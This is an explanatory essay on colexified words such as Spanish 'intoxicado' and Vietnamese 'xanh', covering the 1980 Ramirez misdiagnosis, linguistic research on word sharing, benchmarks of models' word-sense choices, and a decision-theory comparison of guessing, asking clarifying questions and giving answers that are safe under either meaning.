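# Words That Merge Dangerous Differences: When an AI Model Should Ask What a User Means

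## When one word covers two things that English names apart

Vietnamese uses one word, *xanh*, for both blue and green, and Russian uses *noga* for both foot and leg. Most such words do no harm, because the context makes the meaning clear or the difference doesn't matter. But a few refer to medicines, poisons or illnesses, and the English word chosen to translate them can determine what treatment a person gets. AI models that translate or give advice in many languages encounter these words in users' messages and use them in replies, so they have to decide whether to choose one meaning themselves or ask the user.

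### The Ramirez case

A well-known injury involving a word of this kind happened in 1980. *Tool Helps Hospital Staff Improve Communications for Patients with Limited English Skills* (Clancy, 2012), an advice column for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes the case. Willie Ramirez, a healthy Spanish-speaking 18-year-old, developed a sudden, intense headache and arrived at a South Florida hospital in a coma. His family told the emergency doctor that they thought he was "intoxicado". Among Cubans, Clancy explains, the word can mean that a person feels ill because of something they ate or drank, and Ramirez had gone to a fast-food restaurant earlier that day. The doctor assumed that it meant a drug overdose and treated Ramirez for one, based on that assumption and a physical examination.

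Ramirez was in fact bleeding into his brain. According to *Legal Risks of Ineffective Communication* (Van Kempen, 2007), doctors treated him for an overdose for nearly three days, until a routine neurological test showed two blood clots, caused by a break in an artery that had been defective since birth. He regained consciousness but never the use of his arms and legs. In an account of the case quoted on the company Canopy's blog, the emergency physician and the intensive care doctor both believed he had overdosed, so neither called in a neurosurgeon for two days. The lawsuit asserted, according to the same account, that Ramirez would have walked out of the hospital if they had called one earlier.

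He sued the hospital, the paramedics and the doctors. Van Kempen puts the settlement at more than $71 million, citing a 1984 magazine article with that figure in its title, and an *Evidence Summary* on the safety of patients with limited English gives the same sum. *Making Language Access to Health Care Meaningful*, by Decola, cites a November 1983 newspaper report headlined "Quadriplegic Gets Million-Dollar Settlement", which would be an odd way to describe $71 million. The larger figure is often repeated, but it is safer to treat it as a reported figure than as a sum known to have been paid.

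The accounts also differ on who did the translating. In Michigan Public's *In The Hospital, A Bad Translation Can Destroy A Life* (2014), Helen Eby, a certified medical interpreter in Oregon, says that an interpreter rendered the word as "intoxicated". Van Kempen writes that nobody in the emergency department spoke Spanish and that the staff worked the word out for themselves. In Clancy's version, the family never asked for an interpreter because Ramirez's 15-year-old girlfriend was giving the doctor some information in English. No interpreter was present in the last two versions, and the mistake looks more like a guess by people who did not realize they were guessing. They probably did not think "intoxicado" needed translating because it looks so much like "intoxicated".

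The sources also disagree on what the word means. Van Kempen writes that the family was trying to say the patient was nauseated. SpanishDict translates *intoxicar* as "to poison" and its reflexive form as "to get food poisoning". Eby gives the broadest meaning, that the person has taken in something that made them sick, whether food, a drug or anything else. If Eby is right, the doctor took a broad word to mean one of the things it covers, when the family meant another.

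The family knew Ramirez as an athlete who did not use drugs, but they did not correct the mistake. Clancy reports that they were reluctant to challenge an authority figure. No one in these accounts asks the family what they thought had poisoned Ramirez.

Vocabulary alone does not explain the injury. The physical examination also suggested an overdose, and the family was wrong to think Ramirez had food poisoning. A perfect translation would have removed one false reason to diagnose an overdose, but no one can know whether the doctor would then have looked for a bleed in time.

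### Colexification and its three sources

The linguist Alexandre François named this general phenomenon colexification. In *Semantic maps and the typology of colexification* (2008), he writes that a language colexifies two distinct senses if it can attach both to the same word form. On Eby's account, Spanish colexifies being sick from food and being sick from drugs. François wanted a purely descriptive term that implies nothing about how two senses came to share a word or how their meanings are related. He also allows for looser links, as when the form for one sense appears inside a longer word for another ("straight" in "straightforward"). This pattern is called partial colexification.

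François finds a word's senses by comparing languages, because each mismatch between them is evidence of a separate sense. English "straight" and French *droit* both cover the straightness of a line, honesty, and going directly to a point, but only the French word means "right-hand", and only the English one covers undiluted whisky and heterosexual people.

The term "colexification" covers three ways two senses can come to share a word, and *Advancing the Database of Cross-Linguistic Colexifications with New Workflows and Data* (Tjuka, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each.

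*Homophony* occurs when changes in pronunciation happen to give two words for unrelated things the same form. English "ear," for example, names both the organ of hearing and the part of a cereal plant that bears the grain.

*Polysemy* arises when a word acquires a second, related sense and keeps the first. German *böse*, for example, means both "angry" and "evil".

In *underspecification*, a word has one broad sense. Vietnamese *xanh* covers all the colours that English divides into blue and green, much as English "red" covers both crimson and scarlet. Vietnamese *tay* (arm or hand) and Russian *noga* (leg or foot) are similarly broad.

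The line between homophony and polysemy is hard to draw in practice, as Tjuka and colleagues point out. It depends on the history of the words, which nobody has recorded for many languages and which speakers do not know. A model can ignore this distinction. Whether or not a word's two senses are related, a speaker who uses it normally means one of them, and the word is then *ambiguous* between two readings. A model does need to distinguish ambiguity from underspecification, because the two call for different questions.

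### What the speaker can answer

When an expression is ambiguous, the speaker can say which meaning they intended. Smithsonian magazine's *Millions of Americans Are Getting Lost in Translation During Hospital Visits* opens with a 1999 case in which a two-year-old girl was brought to a Massachusetts emergency room with a very painful shoulder. Her mother kept crying out "se pegó". The resident took this to mean "she was hit" by another person, though Spanish speakers more often say it of a child who has hit herself by accident. X-rays showed a fractured collarbone, so the choice of meaning determined whether the injury looked like an accident or a possible assault. The mother knew which she meant, and could have told the resident if asked one question in Spanish.

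With a broad word, by contrast, speakers may not have any of the narrower meanings in mind, even if they know which one applies. Tjuka and colleagues break the English word "sister" down into four narrower concepts that some languages name separately: a man's older sister, a man's younger sister, a woman's older sister and a woman's younger sister. An English speaker who mentions "my sister" doesn't mean any one of the four in particular, but knows whether she is older or younger and can say so if asked.

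In other cases the speaker has no more specific meaning in mind. François imagines surveying nine languages that use one word for "straight" in any direction, and then a tenth with separate words for horizontally straight and vertically straight. A speaker of the tenth language might well ask an English speaker which kind of straight line they wanted, but the English speaker may never have thought about it and may not care. The same gap can be more serious with illnesses. If a language has one word for every kind of poisoning, someone who uses it to say that a relative has been poisoned may have no idea what the poison was.

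The Ramirez family stood somewhere between these positions. They had a false belief about the cause, and the word did not express it. If the doctor had asked, "Do you mean food poisoning or a drug overdose?", they would have answered "food poisoning", and he would have learned what they thought but nothing about the bleed. It would have been more useful to ask about events, such as what the patient had eaten or taken and how the illness began. That might have brought out the sudden headache.

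When a model asks what a user means by a broad word, it should ask for facts and leave room for "I don't know". If it makes the user choose between two English categories, the user may pick one without knowing which is right, and the model may then treat that answer as settled.

Telling the two situations apart is difficult. François acknowledges that an English speaker may experience the "frank" and "honest" senses of "straight" as a single meaning. He separates them anyway, because French *droit* covers one and not the other, and he accepts that this may misdescribe what English speakers perceive. This is sensible for comparing languages, but it means that a catalogue of colexifications, such as the CLICS database that Tjuka and colleagues work on, can show where a language uses one word for two concepts without showing whether its speakers feel any choice between them.

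### Merged words in the question and in the answer

A merged word can do damage at two points in an exchange with a model. It may stand in the input, where the user has written it and the model must interpret it. Here is an invented example, with the Spanish message above and two possible English readings below:

> Mi hijo está intoxicado. ¿Qué hago?  
> "My son has food poisoning. What do I do?" / "My son has taken an overdose. What do I do?"

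Advice that suits a mild stomach upset, such as rest and fluids, could delay urgent treatment by hours for a child with an overdose. But the user knows the most about the situation and can still answer a question.

The merged word may also stand in the output, where the model has written it and the user must interpret it. In this second invented example, the model is translating an English instruction into Vietnamese for someone who has one blue tablet and one green one:

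> Take the blue tablet in the morning.  
> Uống viên thuốc màu xanh vào buổi sáng. ("Take the blue/green tablet in the morning.")

Here the model lost information that was in the English. It has no reason to ask the user which tablet is meant, because the English specifies it. It needs a longer phrase, and Vietnamese has several that compare the shade to leaves or to the sky. Noticing that one is needed is harder, because the Vietnamese sentence is grammatical and, as far as it goes, correct. Back-translation, which means translating the text back into the source language to check it, may not expose the problem either, because *xanh* can come back as "blue". The user sees an ordinary instruction and may take the wrong tablet without suspecting that the instruction is ambiguous.

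When a merged word is in the input, the model lacks information that the user may have. A policy of asking questions doesn't help when the merged word is in the output, because then the user lacks information that the model had.

### English merges concepts too

English also has words that merge things other languages name separately. "Drug" covers both prescribed medicines and street narcotics, which many languages keep apart. A nurse who asks "Are you taking any drugs?" may hear "no" from a patient on blood thinners. A model that translates the question into Spanish has to choose between *medicamentos* and *drogas*, and the second will make many patients think of illegal substances. Because the ambiguity is in the English, the model would have to ask the nurse to clarify.

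François warns that a list of senses built from one language is at first biased towards that language, and that the bias fades only as the comparison takes in others. The same is true of any list of "dangerous" words made from English, because it records the places where English makes a distinction and another language does not. A list made from Vietnamese or Spanish would be different and would include English words. English serves as a reference point because so much of the research uses it as one, though its distinctions are no more correct than those of any other language.

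### Four policies

A model that receives the message about the intoxicated son has four broad courses open to it.

The model can guess what the user means from context. For safety, the best guess is the reading with the lowest expected loss if the model acts on it without asking. That loss depends on how likely each reading is and how much harm a wrong guess would do, so the best guess may not be the most likely reading.

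The model can ask the user which meaning applies. If the word is merely broad, it can ask what happened, for example what the person swallowed and when.

The model can give an answer that would do no serious harm under either reading. For example, it might tell the parent to call an emergency number at once if the boy is drowsy, confused or hard to wake, whatever he ate or took.

The model can also hand the matter over to a qualified human. An interpreter can help with speech, or a translator with text. Either should have tested language skills and training in health terminology and ethics. The boy may also need a doctor.

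## The case for letting context decide the meaning

Spanish uses *dedo* for both a finger and a toe, and Spanish speakers rarely need to ask which. If new shoes pinch someone's *dedo*, it is a toe. The case for inference is that a model can treat merged words the same way, by choosing the meaning that fits the rest of the message and answering. If the parent of the boy who is *intoxicado* adds that the whole family ate the same mussels and three people are vomiting, the model wastes time by asking whether the parent means food poisoning or an overdose.

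### Why merged words survive

A small vocabulary is easy to learn but leaves listeners guessing, while one with a word for every shade of meaning would be precise but impossible to remember. Linguists who study efficient communication argue that languages fall between these extremes and let one word cover several meanings mainly where this causes little confusion.

*Conceptual similarity and communicative need shape colexification* (Karjus, Blythe and colleagues, 2021) tested the idea with a two-player code game. In each round, both players saw the same two English nouns. One player had to convey one of the nouns with a single made-up word, such as "fuwo", and the other had to guess which noun it stood for. Each game had ten nouns but only seven made-up words, so some words had to stand for more than one noun. Six of the nouns formed three pairs of near-synonyms, such as "rain" and "drizzle".

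The researchers then varied how often players had to tell the near-synonyms apart. In the baseline version, every possible pair of nouns came up three times in 135 rounds. In the other version, each pair of near-synonyms came up eleven times, while "rain" and an unrelated noun came up together only twice. Among 41 pairs of Edinburgh students, if a player reused a word for one near-synonym late in the game, the estimated probability that they were also using it for the other was 0.69 in the baseline version and 0.29 in the other version. A repeat with 53 pairs of online workers gave 0.72 and 0.46. One pair of players ended up with a single word for "rain" and "style", which works well if the two rarely come up together.

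Real vocabularies show a similar pattern. *When do languages use the same word for different meanings?* (Brochhagen and Boleda, 2022) covers 1,453 meanings in 1,259 languages from the CLICS database. It measures how related two meanings are using Dutch and English data on how similar the contexts of the two words are and how readily people think of one when given the other. It then models whether a language uses one word for both, allowing for the habits of related and neighbouring languages. Meanings are more likely to share a word the more related they are, but only up to a point. Finger and toe, which share a word in at least 135 languages, are related but not easy to confuse. Tuesday and Thursday are more closely related than calf and cattle, but the model gives them a lower chance of sharing a word.

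Brochhagen and Boleda attribute this to the risk of confusion. Someone who hears "go left" needs to know that it doesn't mean "go right", and very little in the situation would reveal the mistake. In a second analysis, opposites shared a word less often than parts and wholes (toe and foot) or kinds and their members (cattle and calf). The evidence that word sharing falls among the most related meanings is weaker. A falling curve fits the data best, but one that levels off also fits, and that would mean the pressure to avoid confusion is weaker than the researchers expected.

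In 2026 Brochhagen led a larger study from Pompeu Fabra University (UPF) in Barcelona, covering 1,995 languages from 193 families. UPF's press release, *Why do both birds and planes have wings?*, reports that the study examined 25,138 cases of full colexification and 193,587 of partial colexification. Languages tend to have separate words for things that come up in the same situations, such as a table and a chair. They are more likely to have a word like "bank", because people seldom discuss rivers and loans together. Where a single word would cause confusion, speakers tend to create related words, such as "grandfather" and "grandmother", before they turn to entirely different ones.

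This research is a good argument for inferring a word's meaning from context. If a merged word kept causing misunderstandings, its speakers would tend to split or lengthen it, so its survival is some evidence that context normally makes its meaning clear.

This is only a tendency, though. At least 40 languages use one word for "lend" and "borrow", even though the two are easy to confuse and the difference can matter a good deal to someone who is owed money. Rare confusions can also be harmful. In the game that Karjus and colleagues ran, all wrong guesses counted equally, and players changed their codes because certain confusions were frequent. A mix-up that happens once in ten thousand conversations and kills someone may do very little to change a vocabulary. Speakers also shape words to suit their own needs, and they talk mostly to each other. The Florida doctor who heard "intoxicado" was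 not one of the word's speakers, and a language model often isn't in the same position as a neighbour either.

### How a model picks a word

Translation researchers use the term *lexical selection* for choosing the translation of a word that best suits the sentence (Barua, Subramanian and colleagues, 2024, *Using Language Models to Disambiguate Lexical Choices in Translation*). Farsi, for example, has different words for the fruit that English calls a "date": *khorma* when it is ripe and dried, *rotab* when it is fresh and soft, and *kharak* when it is unripe. A translator of "she brings me dried dates" should choose *khorma*.

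Older software made such choices with hand-written rules. Wright (2026), the translation engine's main developer, describes one commercial program in *The Logovista English–Japanese Machine Translation System*. LogoVista worked out the grammatical analyses of an English sentence and scored them with components its developers called "experts". Some favoured common word senses over rare ones, and others rewarded nouns that suited their verbs and penalised those that did not. A single sentence could have around 10^35 possible interpretations, so the program had to discard most of them early.

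A language model has no such list of rules. It goes through roughly these steps:

1. The software puts the source sentence into a prompt, together with the instructions and anything else it has, such as earlier messages.
2. The model's layers adjust the internal representation of each word in the light of the words around it, so that "date" beside "dried" comes to differ from "date" beside "dinner".
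3. The model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. Because "dried" appears in the sentence, *khorma* gets a higher probability than *rotab*.
4. The software adds a likely piece to the translation and repeats the process until the sentence is complete.

Some models seem to choose a concept before they choose a word. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) reads off what Llama 3 and Aya Expanse would predict at intermediate layers and finds English words before words of the target language appear, though it finds no English stage in mGPT. *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (2025) finds many correct answers in the middle layers in a language other than the target, and *Translation Heads* (2026) describes the detour through English-like representations as a recurring finding. A model that works this way may settle on one English concept for a broad word even when the target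 language has an equally broad word and no choice was necessary.

The procedure always produces a word, however uncertain the model is. A model that gives one translation a probability of 51% and another 49% can produce the same fluent sentence as a model that is nearly certain, and the user cannot see the difference. Models also tend to choose one meaning when the ambiguity is deliberate. *Last Translation Benchmark* (2026) includes the old Latin oracle "Ibis redibis nunquam in bello morieris", which can mean that a soldier will return safely or that he will die in battle, depending on where the reader pauses. A good German translation should allow both readings, but most models fail to do this.

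### How often the pick is right

Barua and colleagues built DTAiLS, a test of lexical selection with 1,377 English sentences and translations into nine languages, including Farsi, Hindi, Japanese and Tamil. They searched translated subtitles, talks and other texts for English words with several possible translations. Three native speakers of each target language then read each English sentence and chose one of the candidate translations for the word. A sentence went into the test only if most of them chose the original translator's word.

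GPT-4, the best model in the test, chose correctly in 67% to 85% of cases, depending on the language, though specialised translation systems did better on Hindi and Telugu. Always choosing the most common translation was more accurate than two small open models in seven of the nine languages. A model that relied on context in 2024 would therefore have made many mistakes, even where native speakers found the context sufficient.

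Newer models are much better at a closely related task, choosing the sense of a marked word in an English passage from a dictionary list. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 models on this task. On 4,861 items, GPT-5.5 scored 95.6%, Claude Fable 5 95.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 94.9%, differences too small to rank the three with confidence. The older GPT-4o-mini scored 82.7%. Many of the remaining errors concern very fine distinctions, such as whether "however" marks a concession or a contrast. When the researchers grouped the senses into broader concepts, the three leading models scored 98.6% or 98.7%.

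The broader score is probably the better guide here, since the difference between a medicine and a poison is broad. At that score, the model picks the wrong concept for roughly one word in 75. The test is easier than translation in one respect, because it gives the model a list of senses to choose from. It is also entirely in English, so it provides little evidence about merged words in Vietnamese or Quechua.

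More surrounding text helps a little. In "The study focuses on a microbe found on Earth", "study" could mean the research or the document describing it, and only a mention of "the report" in the next sentence shows which. Philippov and colleagues compared a prompt containing only the sentence with one that also included neighbouring sentences and synonyms for each sense. With the fuller prompt, GPT-5.5's score rose from 94.2% to 95.2%, and Claude Opus 4.8's from 91.8% to 94.2%. The neighbouring sentences alone added just under one point on two smaller models.

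Both tests, however, leave out sentences whose meaning people could not settle. In DTAiLS, native speakers agreed with the original translator on 81% of the Latvian sentences they checked but only 59% of the Farsi ones, and the test excluded the rest. Philippov and colleagues had three lexicographers review 363 doubtful items and removed 56 because the reviewers could not answer or did not agree. This is reasonable in a test that needs a correct answer for every item, but the scores therefore describe how well models use context when it settles the meaning. In use, models also get sentences whose context leaves the meaning unclear.

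Rare meanings are another weak point. *DiBiMT* (Martelli, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) reports that translation systems still struggle with ambiguous words, especially in their less frequent senses. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) cites a 2026 overview by Roberto Navigli that describes persistent failures of this kind in language models. High average accuracy can hide these failures. If a word usually means a medicine and occasionally a poison, a model can be right nearly every time and still do badly on the poison sense, where mistakes matter most.

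### Giving the model more to go on

A developer can improve the model's guess without troubling the user, for example by stating what kind of text the model is dealing with. In *DMDTEval* (Man, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the small open model Qwen-2.5-7B translated "system" in a legal text as the Chinese word for a technical system. When the prompt specified that the text was about law, the model correctly chose the word for a framework.

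The effect varied with the prompt. The researchers scored English-to-Chinese translations with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely the wording matches a human translation. When the prompt told the model to work step by step, naming the subject raised the average score from 33.4 to 34.0, but having the model identify the subject on its own lowered it to 32.6. When the prompt already contained sample translations, subject labels slightly lowered the score. These differences are small and come from a small model, but they suggest that a label helps most when it adds information the model lacked.

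Another way is to put dictionary information into the prompt. *MedCOD* (Salim, Fu and colleagues, 2025) does this for medical translation from English to Spanish. It uses GPT-4o-mini to pick out the medical terms in a sentence, then gathers translations and synonyms of each term in several languages, some from GPT-4o-mini and some from the Unified Medical Language System, a large collection of medical vocabularies. The prompt lists these in lines such as "X means Y", followed by the sentence to translate. In one example, the added entries help a model translate "transposition of the great vessels", a heart defect, as "la transposición de los grandes vasos", although "vessels" can also mean ships or containers in English.

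On 100 test sentences, adding dictionary entries to the prompt raised the open model Phi-4's BLEU score from 18.8 to 32.7. Further training on translated medical articles raised it to 42.5 without the dictionary and 44.2 with it. Llama-3.1-8B gained about three points from the dictionary before the extra training and nothing after it. GPT-4o-mini, used as a baseline, scored 43.6. Dictionary entries therefore seem most useful to a model that doesn't know the vocabulary well.

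BLEU is a poor measure of how well a model handles ambiguous words, because one wrong word in a long sentence barely changes the score. Martelli and colleagues conclude that standard translation tests are ineffective for this purpose. The gains in MedCOD may come largely from better terminology and smoother Spanish, with some from disambiguation.

The DTAiLS study offers more direct evidence. Barua and colleagues had GPT-4 write short rules that explain when to use each translation, such as the rule that *khorma* is the ripe, dried fruit. Giving these rules to the small open models raised their accuracy by up to 23 percentage points, and in some languages they matched or beat GPT-4. The small models could apply a distinction once it was explained. But a dictionary entry or rule only helps if the sentence contains a clue to the meaning. If a word means both "medicine" and "pesticide", a model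 can't use a dictionary alone to work out which bottle the user is holding.

### Users who would rather not be asked

Asking questions has drawbacks too. Wright reports that LogoVista's developers put considerable effort into tools that let users guide the translation. Users could mark which words in a sentence belonged together, or choose between alternative Japanese translations of a word or phrase. The tools worked, but users rarely used them. Wright writes that they "overwhelmingly preferred fully automatic translation", even when the result was imperfect.

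This testimony is useful because LogoVista was a commercial product, sold for about two decades from 1992. But Wright gives no usage figures and wrote about 13 years after last working on the system, partly from memory. Marking the structure of an English sentence is also harder than answering "What did your son eat or take?" And many of LogoVista's customers in Japan were presumably reading someone else's English, so they may not have known what the writer meant. A parent describing a sick child is better able to answer and has more reason to.

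Still, the finding points to a problem for any policy of asking. Ordinary sentences contain so much ambiguity, as LogoVista's astronomical number of interpretations shows, that a model that asked about all of it would never reach the answer. Even a cautious model has to use context to decide which words to ask about, and then to interpret the reply, which may contain another merged word. Every policy therefore relies on inference, and the disagreement is about when a model should stop inferring and ask.

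### When the context fits both readings

Context helps only to the extent that it is more likely under one reading than under the other. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes this exact. For two readings A and B:

> odds of A against B after the context = odds before × (probability of the context if A is right ÷ probability of the context if B is right)

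Suppose a farmer's language has one word for an animal medicine and a pesticide, and people who use the word mean the medicine four times as often. The farmer asks, "How much of this per litre?" People mix the medicine with water for a drinking trough and the pesticide with water for a sprayer, so the question is about equally likely either way and the odds stay at four to one. A model that assumes the medicine will be wrong one time in five. If the farmer mentions a trough, and people are 50 times as likely to mention one when they mean the medicine, the odds rise to 200 to one. A guess then looks much safer, but whether it is safe enough depends on how much harm a wrong dose would do.

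A more capable model has the same problem. It may estimate the four-to-one odds more accurately, but it can't extract information that the message doesn't contain. A longer message doesn't help if the extra sentences, such as ones about the price of the bottle, fit both products equally well.

Research on efficient communication suggests that such words should be fairly uncommon, because languages tend to have different words for things that turn up in the same situations. But when a language uses one word for two such things, context is least reliable for telling them apart, because the overlap in their uses removes the clues a model would need.

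Fantinuoli (2025), in *Vision-Grounded Machine Interpreting*, tested the translation of sentences whose wording doesn't settle their meaning. In Italian, for example, "Passami la chiave" can mean "Pass me the key" or "Pass me the wrench". Fantinuoli wrote or selected 40 sentences that each contained an ambiguous word like this and no other clue to its meaning, and paired each with a picture that showed which meaning was intended. GPT-4o then translated the sentences under four conditions. Each sentence had two equally likely meanings, so random guessing would score about 50%.

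| What GPT-4o received | Correct translations |
|---|---|
| The sentence alone | 21 of 40 (52.5%) |
| The sentence and a written description of the picture | 34 of 40 (85%) |
| The sentence and the picture itself | 29 of 40 (72.5%) |
| The sentence and a description of an unrelated picture | 21 of 40 (52.5%) |

Given only the sentence, the model did no better than a coin toss. The low score is partly by design, since Fantinuoli removed the clues on purpose, and it doesn't show how often real conversations lack them. The percentages are also rough because the test had only 40 sentences. But the rise to 85% is large enough to be convincing, and it came from adding information about the surroundings, without changing the model.

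The mismatched descriptions in the last row came from unrelated scenes and mostly had no bearing on the ambiguous word, so they are weak evidence for Fantinuoli's view that misleading context does no harm. A description that pointed to the wrong meaning, such as one of a workshop when the speaker actually wanted the door key, could well push the score below 50%. The pictures also didn't help with sentences whose grammar was ambiguous, such as "Paul bought green shirts and shoes", where the shoes may or may not be green.

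*VIDA* (2026), a later dataset from other researchers, collects more examples of this kind, in which the text allows several valid translations of a term and only an accompanying image shows which is right. People talking in the same place can see what is around them. A neighbour who hears the farmer's question can see whether there is a sprayer on the ground, and a merged word may cause no trouble for generations among people who talk this way. A model that reads the same question in a chat window has only the text, unless the farmer attaches a photo of the label or the model asks for one.

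## The case for asking, or for an answer safe under both meanings

A model that can't see what is in a bottle can ask the user, or it can give an answer that does no serious harm whatever the bottle holds. Either way, the model avoids guessing which meaning of a merged word applies. A question takes the user's time and helps only if the user answers correctly. A safe answer needs no reply, but it tells users less than they wanted to know. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, offers a way to weigh these drawbacks against the harm of a wrong guess.

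### Expected loss and the value of information

The *expected loss* of a guess is the harm it would do on average, with each reading counted according to its probability:

> expected loss of a guess = sum over all readings of (probability of the reading × harm the guess does if that reading is right)

The *value of information* is the amount by which a piece of information lowers, on average, the expected loss of the best guess. *Value-of-Information*, a set of notes on Stanford's AI site, defines it as the increase in the best expected utility that a decision-maker can reach with the extra information, where utility is loss with the sign reversed. According to the notes, free information can't make a decision-maker worse off, and it has no value to someone who will make the same decision anyway.

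Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turn the idea into a procedure for language models:

1. The model assigns a probability to each thing the user might mean and finds the action with the highest expected utility.
2. It drafts a few questions and estimates how likely each possible reply is.
3. For each reply, it revises the probabilities and finds the best action again.
4. It averages those results over the replies and subtracts the utility from step 1. The difference is the value of the question.
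5. It subtracts the cost of asking. If any question still has a positive value, the model asks the best one, and otherwise it acts.

The rule is therefore to ask when the question costs less than the loss it removes on average.

The more common method is to ask until the model's confidence passes a fixed level, such as 90%. Dong and colleagues compared this with their own method in a guessing game that mixed low and high stakes. Identifying an animal from a list of 100 earned one point, and diagnosing one of 15 diseases from a real conversation between doctor and patient earned ten. When each question deducted 0.01 points, their method scored 14.14 and the best confidence threshold scored 11.49. Across all their tasks and question penalties, their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. It still depends on the model's own probabilities, so it can't help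 a model that has never learned that a word also means "pesticide".

### A parent asks about a dose

Suppose a parent writes in a language with one word for medicine and pesticide, and asks how much of it a child may take. The numbers below are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. The probability that the parent means a pesticide is 0.03. If the model mistakes a pesticide for a medicine and gives a dose, the loss is 1,000. If it mistakes a medicine for a pesticide, the loss is 20, because it frightens the parent and the child misses a dose. Asking which one the parent means has a loss of 2. An answer safe under both meanings has a loss of 5, because it is longer and may delay the medicine.

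| Policy | Calculation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Guess "medicine" | 0.03 × 1,000 | 30 |
| Guess "pesticide" | 0.97 × 20 | 19.4 |
| Give the safe answer | fixed cost | 5 |
| Ask, if replies are always right | 2 + 0 | 2 |
| Ask, if 10% of replies are wrong | 2 + (0.03 × 0.1 × 1,000) + (0.97 × 0.1 × 20) | 6.94 |
| Ask, if replies carry no information | 2 + 19.4 | 21.4 |

The parent almost certainly means a medicine, but a model that has to guess should treat the bottle as pesticide, because mistaking pesticide for medicine is 50 times as harmful as the reverse. That guess still has an expected loss of 19.4. If the parent's reply is reliable, asking replaces that loss with a loss of 2. The model could also get the loss down to 5 without asking, by giving an answer that is safe under both meanings, which reduces the advantage of asking to 3.

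A confidence threshold would fail here, because a model that asks only when its confidence is below 90% would give the dose at 97% without asking. Methods that look for disagreement among several sampled replies would often fail too. If a model sampled eight interpretations of the message according to their true probabilities, all eight would be "medicine" 78% of the time, and the message would look unambiguous.

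Guessing "medicine" is better than asking a reliable question only when the probability of pesticide is below 0.002, or one in 500, because the guess has an expected loss of 1,000 times that probability. This is a demanding standard. The leading models that Philippov and colleagues tested on English chose the wrong broad concept for about one word in 75, although a model can be surer of some words than of others. Guessing "pesticide" is better than asking only when the probability of pesticide is above 0.9.

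Doctors reason in the same way about tests. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes two thresholds introduced by Pauker and Kassirer. A doctor should rule the disease out without testing if its probability is below the lower threshold, treat without testing if it is above the upper one, and test only in between. The range between the thresholds depends on the accuracy of the test, just as the range in which asking is worthwhile depends on the accuracy of the parent's reply. If one reply in ten is wrong, asking is better than either guess only when the probability of pesticide is between about 0.004 and 0.14.

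### When the reply may be wrong

A parent may give a wrong reply because someone poured pesticide into an old syrup bottle, or because they misread the question or just tapped the first option. If one reply in ten is wrong, whichever substance the bottle holds, a reply of "medicine" leaves a 0.3% chance of pesticide, and the model's best choice is to give the dose. After a reply of "pesticide", the bottle still probably holds medicine, because medicine was much more likely to begin with, but the 22% chance of pesticide is far too high to give a dose. Acting on the replies in this way loses 6.94 in total, so the safe answer is better because it loses only 5.

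The model could also ask, then give the safe answer if the parent says "pesticide". That lowers the loss to 5.62, which is still worse than giving the safe answer without asking. If the model instead acts on whatever the parent says, asking is better than giving the safe answer only when fewer than about 6% of replies are wrong.

If replies carry no information, the model faces the same choice as before and has lost 2 by asking. This can happen when parents guess at random because they don't understand the question.

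A user's correct reply also doesn't help if the model lacks the facts needed to use it. In *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions from Google searches, many of them ambiguous, and then on versions that spelled out the intended meaning. Accuracy rose from 59.1% to 68.7% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, but only from 33.1% to 33.7% for the small model Qwen3-8B, which often lacked the facts under any reading. Similarly, asking about the bottle does little to help a model supply a child's dose if it lacks the correct figure.

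### Questions that get a usable reply

The obvious question, "Do you mean the medicine or the pesticide?", may use the same word for both when translated into the parent's language, so it wouldn't distinguish them. The model should instead describe each one in that language, with phrases such as "the kind a sick person swallows" and "the kind people spray on crops".

*What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions that help check such descriptions. A valid clarification must lead to a single answer, and that answer must be correct for the original question. In the paper's example, a user asks who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*, which has different answers for the 1967 and 2016 films. "The 1967 film" meets both conditions. For the parent's bottle, "the liquid kind" fails the first condition because medicines and pesticides can both be liquid.

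Offering two choices also has a drawback. *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2025) reviews survey research in which the selection and order of the options influence what people choose. Open questions avoid this but can take more effort to answer, so some people skip them or reply carelessly. Dong and colleagues restrict their models to multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions because the possible replies are easy to list, which helps with the calculation. These formats work less well for a parent whose situation fits neither choice.

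The model can avoid some wrong replies by asking for something the user can observe. A parent can answer "What does the label say?" or "Can you send a photo of it?" without classifying the product. A parent who wrongly believes that the bottle holds cough syrup will confidently choose "medicine", but may still copy out a label that names an insecticide. If this reduces wrong replies from 10% to 3%, asking loses about 3.5 and again does better than the safe answer. When a child has already swallowed something, the model can also ask about symptoms. Observable facts matter even more when the user has used a broad illness word, because they may have no narrower meaning to report.

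The question should also bear on the decision. Asking the child's age may tell the model a lot, since the right dose of a medicine depends on it, but the answer won't show whether the bottle is safe to drink from. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) draws this distinction in experiments that compare its system, REVOIR, with a variant. REVOIR asks only when the net value of asking is higher than the value of acting at once, while the variant seeks the most informative reply, whatever its effect on the outcome.

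Users seem to notice whether a question is precise or vague. *Curiosity by Design* (2025) reports a user study in which people preferred a coding assistant's questions to a baseline's for precision and focus in 68% of cases. A worried parent's situation is very different from a programmer's, but a parent has at least as much reason to want a focused question.

### Answers that hold under either reading

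A safe answer to the parent might read:

> Don't give your child any of it yet. If your child has already swallowed some, call a poison centre or the emergency number now. If the label says it kills insects or weeds, no amount is safe to swallow. If it is a medicine for people, follow the dose on the label for your child's age, or ask a pharmacist.

The last two sentences give separate advice for each meaning. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) tests this format with a model that lists each interpretation with its answer in a single reply. On ambiguous conversational questions and database requests, the model did better than even the best version of a system that asked a clarifying question and then answered. But reading the wrong line of a database answer doesn't harm anyone, so the result may not hold for requests where following the wrong answer is dangerous.

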